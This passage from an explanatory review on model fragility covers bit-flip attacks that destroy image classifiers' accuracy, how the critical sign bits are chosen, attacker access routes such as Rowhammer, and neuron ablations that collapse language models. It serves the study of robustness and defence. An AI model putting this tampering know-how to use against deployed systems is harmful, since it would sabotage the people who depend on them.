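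Large weights mattered much more as a group. Adding the same small constant to the largest tenth of ResNet-18's weights lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45.2 points, compared with 6.3 points for a random tenth. Multiplying the weights instead widened the gap, to 74.4 points against 5.1, but that comparison is less fair because multiplication changes large weights more.

In the last experiment, Chen and colleagues permanently set a tenth of the weights to zero and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. The networks recovered from losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights, which left accuracy on CIFAR-10 near 10% in both ResNets, no better than guessing among ten classes. When they divided the largest tenth more finely, they found that the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band near the top 0.1% of weights. The networks could recover almost fully from losing any of the other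 bands.

Even 0.1% of ResNet-18's weights is about 11,000 connections, which could be spread over many channels. Chen and colleagues also caution that they ran no significance tests, and that some of the failure to recover after losing the largest tenth may be due to the general loss of capacity. They used no adversarial images, so the study shows that a small part of a network can be hard to replace, but not that attacks act through it.

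### Two flipped bits

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, one of which, the sign bit, records whether the weight is positive or negative. Flipping it turns 0.8 into −0.8. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) showed that flipping two carefully chosen sign bits in ResNet-50 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to about 0.2%, a relative drop of 99.8%.

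They chose the bits in two ways. The "pass-free" method picks the largest weights in the network's first ten layers, with at most one from each kernel, and doesn't need to run the network. The "one-pass" method also runs the network once on random noise and uses the gradient to estimate how much each weight matters. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each network lost.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Pass-free, 2 flips | Pass-free, 10 flips | One-pass, 2 flips | One-pass, 10 flips |
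|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 48.5% | 95.8% | 27.7% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | 73.4% | 53.8% | 88.9% | 53.8% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 22.3% | 70.6% | 22.3% | 70.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 6.6% | 51.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 9.1% | 32.4% | 9.1% | 32.4% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 0.5% | 25.0% | 2.5% | 27.0% |

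The result for ResNet-50 is far from typical. Two flips destroyed MobileNetV2's accuracy with either method, but ResNet-152 kept about two thirds of its accuracy after ten. ResNet-50's accuracy collapsed after two flips only with the one-pass method. The pass-free results for ResNet-50 are also uncertain, because the paper's full listing gives a loss of 40.8% after eight flips, while another table gives 99.7%.

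Galil and colleagues found no clear link between a network's size and its vulnerability. Ten pass-free flips reduced EfficientNet-B4's accuracy by 97.8% but reduced the larger EfficientNet-B5's by only 22.2%.

In many of the 48 ImageNet networks tested, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. This control is much stronger than those in most studies of adversarial images, and it shows that a tiny set of weights can be critical for accuracy.

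A weight's position also matters, most clearly in ShuffleNetV2. Flipping its two largest weights, which are in late layers, removed only 0.15% of its accuracy, while flipping two large weights in the first two layers removed 99.6%. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that size alone is a poor guide to a weight's importance.

The flips also interact, so adding up their individual effects would give the wrong total. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips removed 81% of the accuracy. A third flip in the same kernel as an earlier one reduced the loss to 47%, because the two errors partly cancelled, while a third flip in a different kernel increased it to 94%.

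These weights form a fixed list that an engineer can protect, unlike most of the neurons that researchers have linked to adversarial images. Galil and colleagues shielded about 250 of ResNet-50's weights, or 0.001%, against an older attack that searches for damaging bits step by step. The average loss of accuracy over one to ten bit flips fell from 93.9% to 39.1%. Shielding 1% of the weights reduced it to 1.3%. MobileNetV2 was harder to protect, and its average loss was still 44.3% with 1% of its weights shielded.

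### Why a corrupted weight is a different threat

An attacker who flips bits must be able to write to the memory or files that hold the network. Galil and colleagues list several ways to do this, including malicious software with control of the operating system and Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. An attacker who alters an image needs no such access and leaves every weight unchanged.

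Flipping a weight's sign can also change a filter's output more than an image attack can. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a first-layer filter's absolute weights add up to 10, an image attack with ε = 8/255 can change the filter's output by at most about 0.31. If one of those weights is 1.0 and the pixel beneath it is 0.5, flipping the weight's sign changes the output by 2 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 1.0, more than three times as much. The weight also stays flipped at every position and for every later image, whereas an attack on an image affects only that image's classification.

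Finding that accuracy depends on a few weights is therefore poor evidence that adversarial attacks use them. A small perturbation may not change a critical neuron's activation enough to cause an error, but it may succeed by changing the activations of hundreds of less important ones.

The bit-flip results suggest where to look for an overlap. Borkar and colleagues' restoration tests also pointed to large filters in early layers, although they restored half a layer at a time, which is far more than two weights. An experimenter could connect the findings by restoring the clean outputs of only the kernels that contain the most damaging sign bits, and comparing the result with restoring the same number of other kernels.

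### Extreme cases in language models

Some language models depend on even smaller parts. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) set three neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters and, by their count, more than 1.1 billion neurons. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, rose from about 10 to 22,400. Its scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills all fell to zero.

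The reported rise of "20 orders of magnitude" comes from a different model, Gemma-7B, which also had three neurons masked. Some models were much less fragile. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reached the threshold for collapse only with 45 neurons masked.

The damage often appeared only when several neurons were masked together. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, masking any three of four critical neurons raised perplexity from 13.5 to no more than 30.2, but masking all four raised it to about 387,000. Testing one neuron at a time, as Diviš and Hrúz and Pravin and colleagues did with image classifiers, would have missed this combined effect.

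Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for critical neurons in models that describe images in words. In LLaVA-1.5-7b, masking four neurons in the language part made the model produce meaningless or empty output, while masking four random neurons had a negligible effect. In InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, causing this failure required masking at least 1,000 neurons in the same kind of layer, and more than 14,000 for pictures of trains.

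The part of LLaVA that processes images was much less fragile. Lu and colleagues had to mask 17% to 30% of its neurons before the descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and even then the model wrote fluent text. In InstructBLIP, the figure was 8% to 26%. Both vision parts are transformers, so the results do not carry over directly to convolutional classifiers, but they give no reason to expect image recognition to show the extreme dependence found in language models.
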